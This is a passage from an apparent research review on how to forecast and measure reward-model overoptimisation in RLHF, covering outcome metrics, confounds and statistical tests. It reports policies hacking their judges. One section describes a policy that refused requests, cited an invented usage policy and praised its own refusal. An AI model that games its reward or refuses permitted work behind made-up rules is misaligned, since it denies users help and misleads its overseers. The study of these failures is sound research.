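To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any n.

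For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten training sets, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Results with exponential tilting were almost identical. The pattern also held for the two larger proxies, where the line in √(log M) explained 98.9% and about 97% of the variation.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the two forms, which are almost linear functions of each other over this range. The tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, the fits explained only about 95–96% of the variation, and log M fitted slightly better for the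 smallest proxy.

They left policy training for future work, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Each peak is also the highest point on a noisy curve, which makes it slightly too high on average. Choosing n on half the prompts and measuring the gold reward on the other half would remove that bias.

If the proxies differ only in how much training data they had, the close fit may also leave almost no variation in the peaks for a landscape feature to explain.

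### Choosing an outcome measure

Researchers have several ways to summarise the curves:

| Measure | What it records | Does the proxy's scale affect it? | Can it be used without a peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at a fixed KL | Gain in proxy reward minus gain in gold reward | Yes | Yes |
| KL at the peak | Divergence at which gold reward is highest | No | No |
| Loss after the peak | Peak gold reward minus gold reward at the KL budget | No | Yes, as zero |
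| Fitted β | How strongly the gold curve bends down | No | Only if the curve clearly bends |
| Normalised drop ratio | Gold gain from optimising the proxy, divided by gold gain from optimising the gold reward | No | Yes |
| Degree of overoptimisation | Area between the proxy and gold curves, divided by the area under the gold curve | Yes | Yes |

"Scale" here means multiplying the proxy's scores after the experiment. Multiplying them beforehand can also change how a policy trains, particularly with a fixed KL penalty.

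The gap between proxy and gold reward at a fixed KL is the most direct measure of divergence, but it can make reward variance look predictive when both only reflect the proxy's scale. Suppose twenty proxies rank responses identically and have the same gold curve, but differ in scale. Proxies with larger scales have higher reward variance, and their rewards also rise more, which widens the gap. Variance would then predict the gap almost perfectly even though every policy is equally good. Normalising the scores before computing either quantity avoids this. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, divide each proxy's rewards by their standard deviation over the whole evaluation pool when they plot the curves.

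The gap can widen while the gold reward is still rising, but the loss after the peak is positive only if the gold reward falls. The loss matters more to a developer worried about making a policy worse, and the gap matters more to one who wants to know how far to trust the proxy's scores.

The KL divergence at which gold reward peaks is easy to interpret, because a developer should have stopped optimising there. It may also depend more on the proxy than on the policy. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, though two policy sizes are too few to establish a rule. The measure is noisy when the peak is flat, as in the example above.

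Fitted β is less useful alone because the location of the peak also depends on α. With β = 0.25, a best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats if α = 1, but at only 1 nat if α = 0.5. A study that uses β should therefore also report α and the peak they imply. Because α and β are in units of gold reward, they can't be compared between studies with different gold models unless the gold rewards are on the same scale.

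The normalised drop ratio is the measure that Wen and colleagues used for their ten reward models. They designed it as a practical substitute for regret, which compares a policy with the best possible policy within the same KL budget. Nobody knows the best possible policy, and holding a training run to an exact KL divergence is difficult. They therefore replace the best possible policy with one optimised directly for the gold reward, using identical settings:

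normalised drop ratio = [G(π) − G(π₀)] / [G(π*) − G(π₀)]

G is average gold reward, π is the policy optimised for the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised for the gold reward. A higher ratio is better, despite the name, and a negative ratio means the policy ended up worse than it started. In the best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward rises by 0.95 at n = 1,000. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, selecting by gold reward itself would raise it by 3.24, so the ratio is 0.29.

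The ratio needs only one extra run per gold reward, and all the proxies can share that run. Its main weakness here is that policies trained with identical settings usually train for the same number of steps, but may move by different amounts in those steps. Measuring every policy at the same KL divergence corrects for this.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two proxies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy trained on the verdicts of a judge that had learned from gold labels, and another trained on the verdicts of the same model without that training. The trained judge's policy reached the higher peak, an Elo rating of 803 from the gold model. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542, so the trained judge was the better proxy only for a developer who would stop at the right time. The paper also reports the average of the top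 five ratings in each run, which is less sensitive than the peak to one lucky checkpoint.

### The degree of overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, combine the whole sweep into one number. They fit the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to both curves, calling the gold curve f and the proxy curve g, and define

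γ = (the integral from 0 to k of |f(x) − g(x)| dx) / (the integral from 0 to k of f(x) dx)

where x is the square root of the KL divergence. They describe k as the largest KL divergence in the sweep, but since x is a square root, the matching upper limit is √5.93, or about 2.4, for their maximum n of 1,024. A γ of zero means that the proxy and gold curves coincide.

They measured γ for 14 public reward models on 500 competition mathematics problems, using true accuracy as the gold reward. With one of their two policies, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. Reward models with a lower γ generally produced better policies, both with best-of-64 and with PPO, where γ explained more than 70% of the variation in accuracy.

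Some of that agreement is built in, because the best-of-64 accuracy on those 500 problems is essentially a point on the same gold curve that is used to calculate γ. The results on a separate set of Chinese college-entrance problems and with PPO are more independent. But the PPO results for the mathematics model ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% across ten reward models, and a single accuracy near 28% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

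γ is roughly the average proxy–gold gap over the sweep, relative to the average gain in gold reward. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how far gold reward falls from a peak, so a proxy whose gold reward never falls can still have a high γ. If gold reward barely rises, the denominator is close to zero and γ becomes very large, so the measure is least stable for the worst proxies.

γ also depends heavily on scale. For the gold curve f(x) = x(1 − 0.25x) and the proxy curve g(x) = x(1 − 0.05x), up to n = 1,000, γ is 0.54. Doubling the proxy's scores raises it to 2.09 and halving them lowers it to 0.24, though neither changes the selected responses or their gold rewards. A study that uses γ therefore has to fix the scale in advance, as it would for the gap.

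Measuring γ for one reward model took over 500,000 scored responses, so Kim and colleagues looked for a smaller test that would predict it. They compared 16 ways of measuring accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. One design, similar to the standard benchmark RewardBench, paired a human-written solution with an incorrect one from GPT-4. Its scores explained at most 3% of the variation in γ, partly because the human solutions were much shorter than the machine-generated ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by length. The best design used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, and counted a success only if every correct solution outscored every incorrect one. It explained 94% of the variation for one policy and 84% for the other.

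A landscape feature would therefore have to be compared with a very good accuracy test that also requires no optimisation, although the test does need correct answers. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating γ as the final goal. The designs that predicted γ best weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results.

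### Runs that never reach a peak

Some proxies won't overoptimise within the range of a study. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on a judge's estimates of the probability that the model's answers were correct, and checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. The gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat throughout training, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy.

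Leaving out runs that end before the peak would remove the safest proxies and make the remaining ones look more alike. Recording the last checkpoint as the peak would also be wrong, because a proxy that might have peaked at 50 nats would get the same value as one that peaked where training stopped. These runs show only that the peak lies beyond the largest divergence tested. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and standard methods for survival data can use it.

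Some proxies are so bad that gold reward falls from the start. In that case, gold reward peaks at zero, the fitted α is zero or negative, and the formulas for the peak don't apply. The run is still informative and belongs in the analysis.

A researcher can reduce the number of censored runs by optimising further. With best-of-n, raising n from 1,000 to 8,192 adds 2.1 nats of divergence for about eight times the samples, and raising it to 60,000 adds 4.1 nats for sixty times. Longer training runs reach larger divergences with less compute. The researcher should use a pilot study to find a range in which most proxies peak, then apply that range to every proxy, because extending only the runs that look safe would give those proxies more chances to fail.

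Noise can also create false peaks. The highest point on a noisy rising curve is often slightly before the end, so the curve appears to peak and then fall slightly. Resampling the prompts and recomputing the curve each time shows how often the fall disappears. If the fall disappears in more than a few per cent of the resamples, it is better to treat the run as having no established peak.

Because of these difficulties, the main outcome should be one that researchers can measure in every run. The gap at a fixed KL budget, with all proxies on a common scale, qualifies as long as every policy reaches the budget. The normalised drop ratio at the same budget is a good second outcome because it is calculated entirely from gold rewards. If a feature predicts both, the result can't be due to how the researcher scaled the proxies' scores.

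## Which confounds must a valid test control?

A landscape feature can correlate with the proxy–gold gap only because both depend on how the researcher built the proxies. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar problem in direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimisation, which infer rewards from the policy's own probabilities. With one of these methods, models whose inferred rewards ranked pairs more accurately also tended to write slightly better summaries. But larger models were better at both, and the relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

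A test needs to control the variables that can change both the feature and the outcome, such as model size. A feature that only reflects size could still predict the gap, but it would add nothing to what a developer could already predict from the parameter count. The KL divergence that a policy reaches needs different treatment, because it may be a result of the landscape's shape.

### Reward-model size

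Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The coefficient β, which controls how strongly the gold curve bends down, fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxies grew. With reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, so β alone described the difference between proxies. In their formula, if α is 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak in gold reward from 20 to 106 nats of KL divergence.

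Reward-model size also changed the landscape. A proxy's best-of-n reward curve depends only on how its scores are distributed over the initial policy's responses, and the coefficients of this curve changed smoothly with size. Gao and colleagues were less confident about these fits than about the fits for gold reward, but a feature that tracks the score distribution would probably have correlated with β in their experiment, even if it had no predictive value beyond parameter count.

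More recent evidence also shows that the reward model's size affects overoptimisation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scores from language-model judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, with a much larger model as the gold judge. Among judges that gave a score without reasoning first, larger ones generally delayed reward hacking and led to a higher peak gold score. All the policies had hacked their judge badly by the end of training.

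The simplest remedy is to give every proxy in the main test the same architecture and size. Repeating the test at a second size shows whether the relationship holds beyond the first. If a study has to mix sizes, it should check the relationship within each size, as Rafailov and colleagues did.

### Amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size. Above that level, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, although α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size.

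More data usually means more training updates, so Gao and colleagues tested the two separately. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons involve as many updates as one pass through 8,000. The extra passes did not change the gold reward, while the extra comparisons raised it substantially. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons (the validation loss) showed the same pattern. It was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

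These losses also roughly indicate how much data can affect reward variance. For a well-calibrated proxy, a loss of 0.686 implies that the scores of two responses typically differ by about 0.24 points, and a loss of 0.655 implies about 0.56 points. Since reward variance is half the average squared difference, it would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.16. In a study that mixed such proxies, high variance would correlate with better gold reward just because the high-variance proxies were trained on more data.

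Changing the amount of data can also change other variables. In their main sweep, Aouad and colleagues took 300 comparisons from each prompt and varied the number of prompts from two to 1,000. They made a single pass through the data with 600 comparisons per update, so the number of updates rose from one to 500. Their scaling law therefore describes the combined effect of more comparisons, more prompts and more updates. Their test of label noise is a better model for a controlled comparison. For each proxy size, they changed only the labels and kept the initial weights, the order of the comparisons and the evaluation responses the same.

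The amount of data a proxy needs may depend on its size. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 43,008 pairs, but reward models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters weren't accurate enough with that many, so they doubled the number for the smaller models. Comparing their small and large models would mix the effects of size and data. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did not need substantially less data to rise above chance, but noted that this contradicted some of their other internal results.

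A test of landscape features should keep the number of distinct comparisons, prompts and updates the same for all proxies, with well over 2,000 comparisons each. If the study varies the amount of data, it needs several proxies at each amount, trained on different random subsets, so that the researcher can check whether the feature distinguishes between proxies trained on the same number of comparisons.

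### Accuracy and validation loss

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this idea. If it were true, a researcher could control for validation loss and ignore size and data.

The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that closer agreement with the gold judge doesn't always make a judge harder to hack. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and here has a maximum of 100. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning scored 85.9, and policies trained on it earned steadily higher gold scores. Another judge of the same size, which also reasoned but had not seen the gold judge's reasoning, scored 85.1, and policies trained on it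 hacked it. Policies trained on a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning also hacked it, although its agreement was higher, at 87.8.

The judge with the rising gold scores may not have been the safest. One policy trained on it learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy that banned them, and praise its own refusal. The gold judge also scored these responses highly. The example is therefore good evidence that judges with similar agreement can lead to different gold curves, but poor evidence about which judge produced better answers.

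Accuracy is another confound, because flipping labels makes a proxy less accurate and also shrinks the differences between its scores. A study should record each proxy's validation loss and its accuracy on the initial policy's own responses. Validation loss is the more important baseline for a practical forecast, because a developer can compute it from the preference data already collected. There is little reason to compute a landscape feature that can't improve on it. Stretching or compressing one proxy's scores is a stronger control, because it changes the landscape without changing accuracy.

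### Reward scale

Rescaling a proxy's rewards changes most landscape features, but its effect on training depends on the optimiser. Gao and colleagues expected reward scale to make little difference to their PPO runs, which used Adam and mostly had no KL penalty.

When training uses a penalty, the proxy's scale determines the penalty's relative strength. Suppose two proxies rank responses identically, but their scores have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The same penalty weight is then four times as strong, relative to the reward, for the second proxy. The policy trained on the first proxy will probably move further and may show a wider gap. Because the first proxy also has 16 times the reward variance, the researcher would find a relationship between variance and the gap that comes entirely from the choice of units.

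A fixed maximum score is another confound. The judges in the study by Liu and colleagues gave scores from 0 to 9, and most policies trained on the non-reasoning judges eventually reached 9. After that, the proxy reward couldn't rise, so the gap between it and the gold reward could grow only if the gold reward fell. An ordinary reward model has no such ceiling, so its gaps shouldn't be compared with those of a capped judge, even after normalising the scores.

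Normalising the scores before measuring any feature, and then using the same penalty weight for every proxy, removes most of the confounding from reward scale. A researcher can check for any remaining effect by training the policy on one proxy at two scales. If the gold curves differ when plotted against KL divergence, scale still affects the results in that set-up.

### Policy size

The policy's size can change a landscape feature even if the proxy stays the same, because the landscape is a function of the policy's weights. It is less clear whether policy size also changes overoptimisation.

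Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. Results were similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a consistent result for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which learned from a weak model that checked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the weak model credited more criteria that a panel of reference judges rejected, and the share of these errors among newly credited criteria grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

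Other studies found clear differences between policy sizes. Rafailov and colleagues found that, with direct alignment methods, a 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further from its starting point than larger ones under the same settings. It began to overoptimise almost immediately, while a 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports the opposite order for policies trained on a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one near step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded part of training ended.

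These findings may conflict less than they seem, because some of the comparisons use training steps and others use KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps, so comparing the policies at equal steps would have made it look safer than comparing them at equal KL. The peaks at steps 130 and 320 don't show whether the larger policy also peaked at a lower divergence.

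The main test should therefore use one initial policy for every proxy. A second policy of a different size can show whether the forecast generalises, but the researcher should analyse its results separately, since the typical value of each feature may differ between the two policies.

### Random seeds

Changing the policy-training seed adds noise to the outcome but not to a feature measured before training, and this noise can be greatest where overoptimisation is worst. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics without regularisation, the standard deviation of true accuracy across three seeds was 0.3 percentage points with an exact checker and 3.8 points with a language-model judge that the policy could fool. A researcher who trains only once per proxy may therefore measure the outcome much less precisely for dangerous proxies than for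 safe ones.

The reward model's seed can affect both the landscape and the outcome, because it determines the order of the training data and often the initial weights of the layer that produces the score. This variation is useful for testing a forecast. Proxies trained with the same recipe but different seeds have the same size, amount of data and lineage, so none of these can explain a correlation between the feature and the gap. But the differences between such proxies may be small, so the test works only if the measurements are precise.

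Averaging over seeds can distort the gold-reward curve. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used eight seeds in nearly all its settings. It grouped the checkpoints from all seeds by KL divergence, then reported the mean and standard deviation of gold reward in each group. This is much better than relying on a single run, but the groups at high KL can contain only the runs that moved furthest. If those runs also exploited the proxy most, the average will fall more steeply than the curve of any single run. Interpolating each run's gold reward at the same KL values before averaging avoids this, as long as every run reaches those values.

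### Shared lineage

A reward model and a policy share a lineage if developers built both from the same earlier model. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that shared lineage matters.

One study first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results. The study then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy started as Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-following model built from Llama 3.1 8B, with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60.3, the score of a comparison model trained directly on the preference data.

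The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. Some, built from Llama's own instruction-tuned model instead of Tulu, had top benchmark scores but often failed to improve the policy with PPO. Tulu and the Llama Instruct models both derive from Llama base models, so a shared base was apparently not enough to prevent this. Performance also dropped when a reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, although the starting model had a stronger effect. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the difference remained.

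These results don't show that mismatched reward models cause more overoptimisation. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a poor result could also mean that the policy learned slowly or never learned much. They also used only one initial policy, so the reward models with a different lineage from the policy were the same ones built from Llama Instruct. Some other weakness of those models could explain the poor results.

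Lineage could affect the landscape too. Razin and colleagues showed that the same reward model can produce a flat landscape for one policy and a steep one for another. A shared starting model is one possible reason. In a study that mixed matched and mismatched proxies, a feature might separate the two groups without predicting overoptimisation within either.

An easy way to control for model lineage and prompt distribution is to build every proxy reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy and use the same prompt distribution throughout. To study the effect of lineage itself, a researcher needs two policies from different model families and proxies built from each, and must train both policies against every proxy. Each proxy then shares a lineage with one policy but not the other, which separates the effect of lineage from the quality of the proxy.

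### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. Best-of-n only selects from the initial policy's outputs, whereas PPO changes the policy through updates that each build on the last.

This is partly because KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including those that affect neither reward. Suppose a policy begins half its answers with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and training makes it always write "Hello". If the greeting doesn't affect the scores, both rewards stay the same, but the divergence rises by 0.69 nats. Ten independent changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than the 5.91 nats of best-of-1,000 sampling. By contrast, raising the frequency of a phrase the proxy overrates from 1% to 50% of responses adds only about 1.6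 nats.

The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, but neither scale makes them fully comparable. When plotting against proxy reward, Gao and colleagues found that PPO at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, and later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

A study should therefore analyse best-of-n and PPO results separately, rather than combine them at, say, 6 nats. Combining them is most misleading when some proxies are tested with only one method, for instance because PPO requires too much compute with the largest ones, since proxy size and method then vary together. If a feature predicts the gap under both methods, the evidence is much stronger than from either alone.

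### Does a KL penalty only stop training early?

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same at every penalty strength. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. But the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the proxy–gold gap. A researcher who measured gold reward could therefore disagree with one who measured the gap about whether the penalty matters. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

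Some later results are consistent with theirs. Liu and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not stop policies from hacking the non-reasoning judges. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with another reinforcement-learning method on two datasets, varying the penalty for both. The two methods reached very similar rewards at the same KL divergence. But the comparison used a reward model's scores and had no separate gold standard, so the gold curves could still have differed.

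The results of Ackermann and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that KL divergence alone determines gold reward. In their summarisation experiment, resetting the reference gave a higher gold reward at a given divergence than any fixed penalty weight they tried. In theory, the best possible policy after i resets is the same as with a fixed penalty i times weaker, so the advantage must come from how training reaches the policy. Weakening the penalty on the same schedule without resetting the reference worked better than a constant penalty but not as well as the resets.

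Their instruction-following experiment gives a more direct reason to doubt that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, yet a 1.5-billion-parameter policy won 27.6% of comparisons with the penalty and 21.7% without it. If the penalty had worked only by ending training sooner, early stopping should have removed most of that difference.

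The choice of algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's limit on each update makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. Ackermann and colleagues used each batch for only one update, which reduced their algorithm to a simple policy gradient without that limit. An explicit penalty may help more in their setup.

Direct alignment methods also vary in how they use KL. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies of three sizes with three such methods and seven penalty strengths. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the weakest penalties, they often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. At the same penalty strength, IPO generally reached a lower KL divergence than the other two methods and overoptimised less. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also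 found that variants of direct preference optimisation differ in how much performance they gain for a given divergence. Penalty strength is therefore even less comparable between methods than divergence.

These methods can't replace reinforcement learning in a test of landscape features. Their inferred rewards change with the policy, so there is no separate proxy whose landscape a researcher could measure before training.

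The main experiment should use one algorithm, with the same learning rate, batch size, clipping and penalty for every proxy. Tuning these settings separately for each proxy gives some proxies more chances to do well, and choosing them by gold reward can hide the overoptimisation that the study is meant to predict. Since the algorithm affects the gold curve, a feature that forecasts overoptimisation with PPO should also be tested with a second algorithm before anyone relies on it more widely.

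### When controlling for KL removes the effect

Size, data, lineage and the other variables above are settled before the policy starts training. The KL divergence that a policy reaches is a result of training, and the landscape's shape may be one of its causes:

steeper landscape → larger changes to the policy → higher KL after 1,000 steps → larger gap

In this chain, KL is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Controlling for it removes part of the real effect, unlike controlling for a confound, which removes a misleading part of a correlation.

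Suppose the gap is 0.20 times the square root of the KL divergence for a flat proxy and 0.25 times the square root for a steep one. After 1,000 steps, the policy trained on the flat proxy has moved 9 nats and the policy trained on the steep proxy has moved 16 nats.

| Comparison | Gap with flat proxy | Gap with steep proxy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
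| At 9 nats | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| At 16 nats | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The difference of 0.40 applies to a developer who will train for 1,000 steps with either proxy, and the difference of 0.15 to one who will stop at 9 nats. More than half of the first difference arises only because the steep proxy moved its policy further. The exact share depends on the KL value used for the comparison, so a study should report results at more than one value.

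The comparison at equal KL is usually more useful for choosing a proxy. A developer can measure KL divergence during training without gold labels and stop when it reaches the budget, so there is little need to forecast it. The comparison at equal steps matters more when nobody monitors the divergence, or when the developer has to plan the length of a run in advance. The results should include both comparisons and the KL divergence that each policy reached. If the feature predicts that divergence and the gap at equal steps, but not the gap at equal KL, it measures training speed. If it doesn't predict the divergence at all, the two comparisons should give similar answers.

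How the researcher holds KL fixed also matters. Measuring the gap after 1,000 steps and adding the final KL to the regression as a control can create a false relationship between steepness and the gap. Suppose that steep landscapes and easily learned shortcuts both raise the final KL, and that shortcuts also widen the gap. A policy trained on a flat proxy that still reached 16 nats probably found a shortcut, since steepness doesn't explain its high KL. Among policies at 16 nats, the flat proxies will therefore tend to have more shortcuts and wider gaps, which makes steepness look safer than it is.

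Recording each policy's gap when it passes 9 nats avoids this problem, because every proxy stays in the comparison whether or not it has a shortcut. Leaving out the policies that never reach 9 nats would bring the problem back, since the remaining flat proxies would again be the ones with shortcuts. The budget should therefore be low enough for every policy to reach it. The same caution applies to proxy reward, because it is also a result of training.

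### Confounds and remedies

| Variable | Why it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model size | Larger proxies spread their scores differently and overoptimise less | Use one size, then repeat the test at another |
| Amount of data | More comparisons can raise both reward variance and gold reward | Fix the number of comparisons, prompts and updates, well above 2,000 comparisons |
| Accuracy and validation loss | Ranking errors can affect both the landscape and the gap | Record both for every proxy, and change the scores' shape without changing their order |
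| Reward scale | It changes most features and the relative strength of a KL penalty | Normalise before measuring or training, and use one penalty weight |
| Policy size | The landscape depends on the policy, and evidence on overoptimisation is mixed | Use one initial policy, and analyse any others separately |
| Policy-training seed | It adds noise, especially for proxies that a policy can exploit | Train several times per proxy and average the outcomes |
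| Reward-model seed | It can change both the landscape and the gap | Train several proxies per recipe and test the feature among them |
| Lineage and training prompts | Mismatched reward models can do well in best-of-n and badly in PPO | Build all proxies from the policy's checkpoint, or use every proxy with two policy families |
| Optimiser and KL penalty | Methods differ in gold reward at the same KL, and a penalty can widen the gap | Keep all settings the same, and analyse each method separately |
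| KL divergence reached | It may be a result of the landscape's shape | Report results at equal steps and at equal KL |

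## What analysis would show that a feature forecasts overoptimisation?

Researchers who study image classifiers have worked for years on a very similar problem, predicting a network's generalisation gap (its error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data) from a number computed on the trained network. Sharpness is one of the most popular candidates. Their methods apply well to reward models, but their findings about sharpness apply less well because they measured the training loss around a finished classifier, whereas a forecast of overoptimisation has to use the reward landscape before training starts.

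### Ten thousand image classifiers

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures. They varied seven training settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, with three values each, and trained a network for each of the 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000 networks. They trained every network to the same training loss, because if they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, differences in training loss could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence serves a similar purpose.

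Kendall's tau over all the networks was a poor test. Depth has a strong effect on generalisation, so a measure that detected depth perfectly and otherwise guessed at random would have a tau of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed tau within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged it across the groups for each setting and across the seven settings. The depth detector scores only 0.11 on this version. The best real measure, a worst-case sharpness that perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, scored 0.516. This is slightly more than the true generalisation gap scores with random noise of 2 percentage points added (0.487).

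They also used conditional mutual information to test how much a measure adds once the training settings are known. For each pair of networks, they recorded which had the higher value of the measure and which had the larger gap. Mutual information is how much knowing one of these reduces uncertainty about the other. They computed it given the values of up to two settings, scaled it to run from 0 to 1, and kept the lowest result over all choices of settings. A measure that only detects depth scores zero, because it adds nothing when depth is known. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054, about the same as the true gap with 5 points of noise (0.050).

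Conditional mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship. A measure based on the largest stretching factor of each layer scored 0.036, the highest of the norm-based measures, although it usually ranked networks in the wrong order. A study that uses this statistic therefore has to check the sign separately.

### When averages hide failures

An average over settings can still hide a serious weakness. In the same experiments, ordinary worst-case sharpness had a tau of 0.716 when only the learning rate varied and −0.359 when only dropout varied. Its average across settings was 0.398, but anyone who used it to choose a dropout rate would usually have chosen badly.

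Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging for this reason. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of settings and ten random seeds each. They defined an environment as two combinations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of 4 against a depth of 5. Ten seeds per combination give 100 comparisons in each environment, and a measure's sign error is the share it gets the wrong way round. They judged each measure by its worst environment. Each of the 24 measures they tested got every comparison wrong in at least one environment. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5.

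Some differences between networks are too small to predict. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error could easily be noise, then dropped environments with too few comparisons left. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width remained. Without this filter, a measure's sign error moves towards 50% because the outcome is close to random. The same problem arises when comparing two proxies whose gaps differ by less than the variation between training seeds.

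Judging a feature by its worst result across several thousand environments is a harsh standard for a practical forecast. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues predicted the size of the gap and compared each measure with a baseline that gave every network the same prediction. Many measures beat the baseline even in the worst case, so they were informative. A developer can use an imperfect feature if they know where it fails, so for reward models it makes more sense to report the worst result over a few named conditions, such as each type of corruption and each optimiser.

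In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) add a test that is closer to a developer's decision. They trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded ones. They then used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets of candidates, without any information about the degraded images. A measure's regret is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap in its set and 1 if it has the largest.

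| Method of choosing | Average regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled to the weights | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Ordinary sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |

Sharpness did much better than chance, but these results don't establish that it did better than validation accuracy, which takes little computation. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated their intervals as if the 26 sets were independent, although some share networks, and that they had not fixed in advance the training-loss threshold for including a network. For one architecture, many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate changed, but did better when weight decay changed.

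They also point out that the network with the smallest gap may have low accuracy on both clean and degraded images. Similarly, a proxy that barely changes the policy will have a small proxy–gold gap but be useless, so a forecasting study should report the gain in gold reward alongside the gap.

### Improving on what a developer already knows

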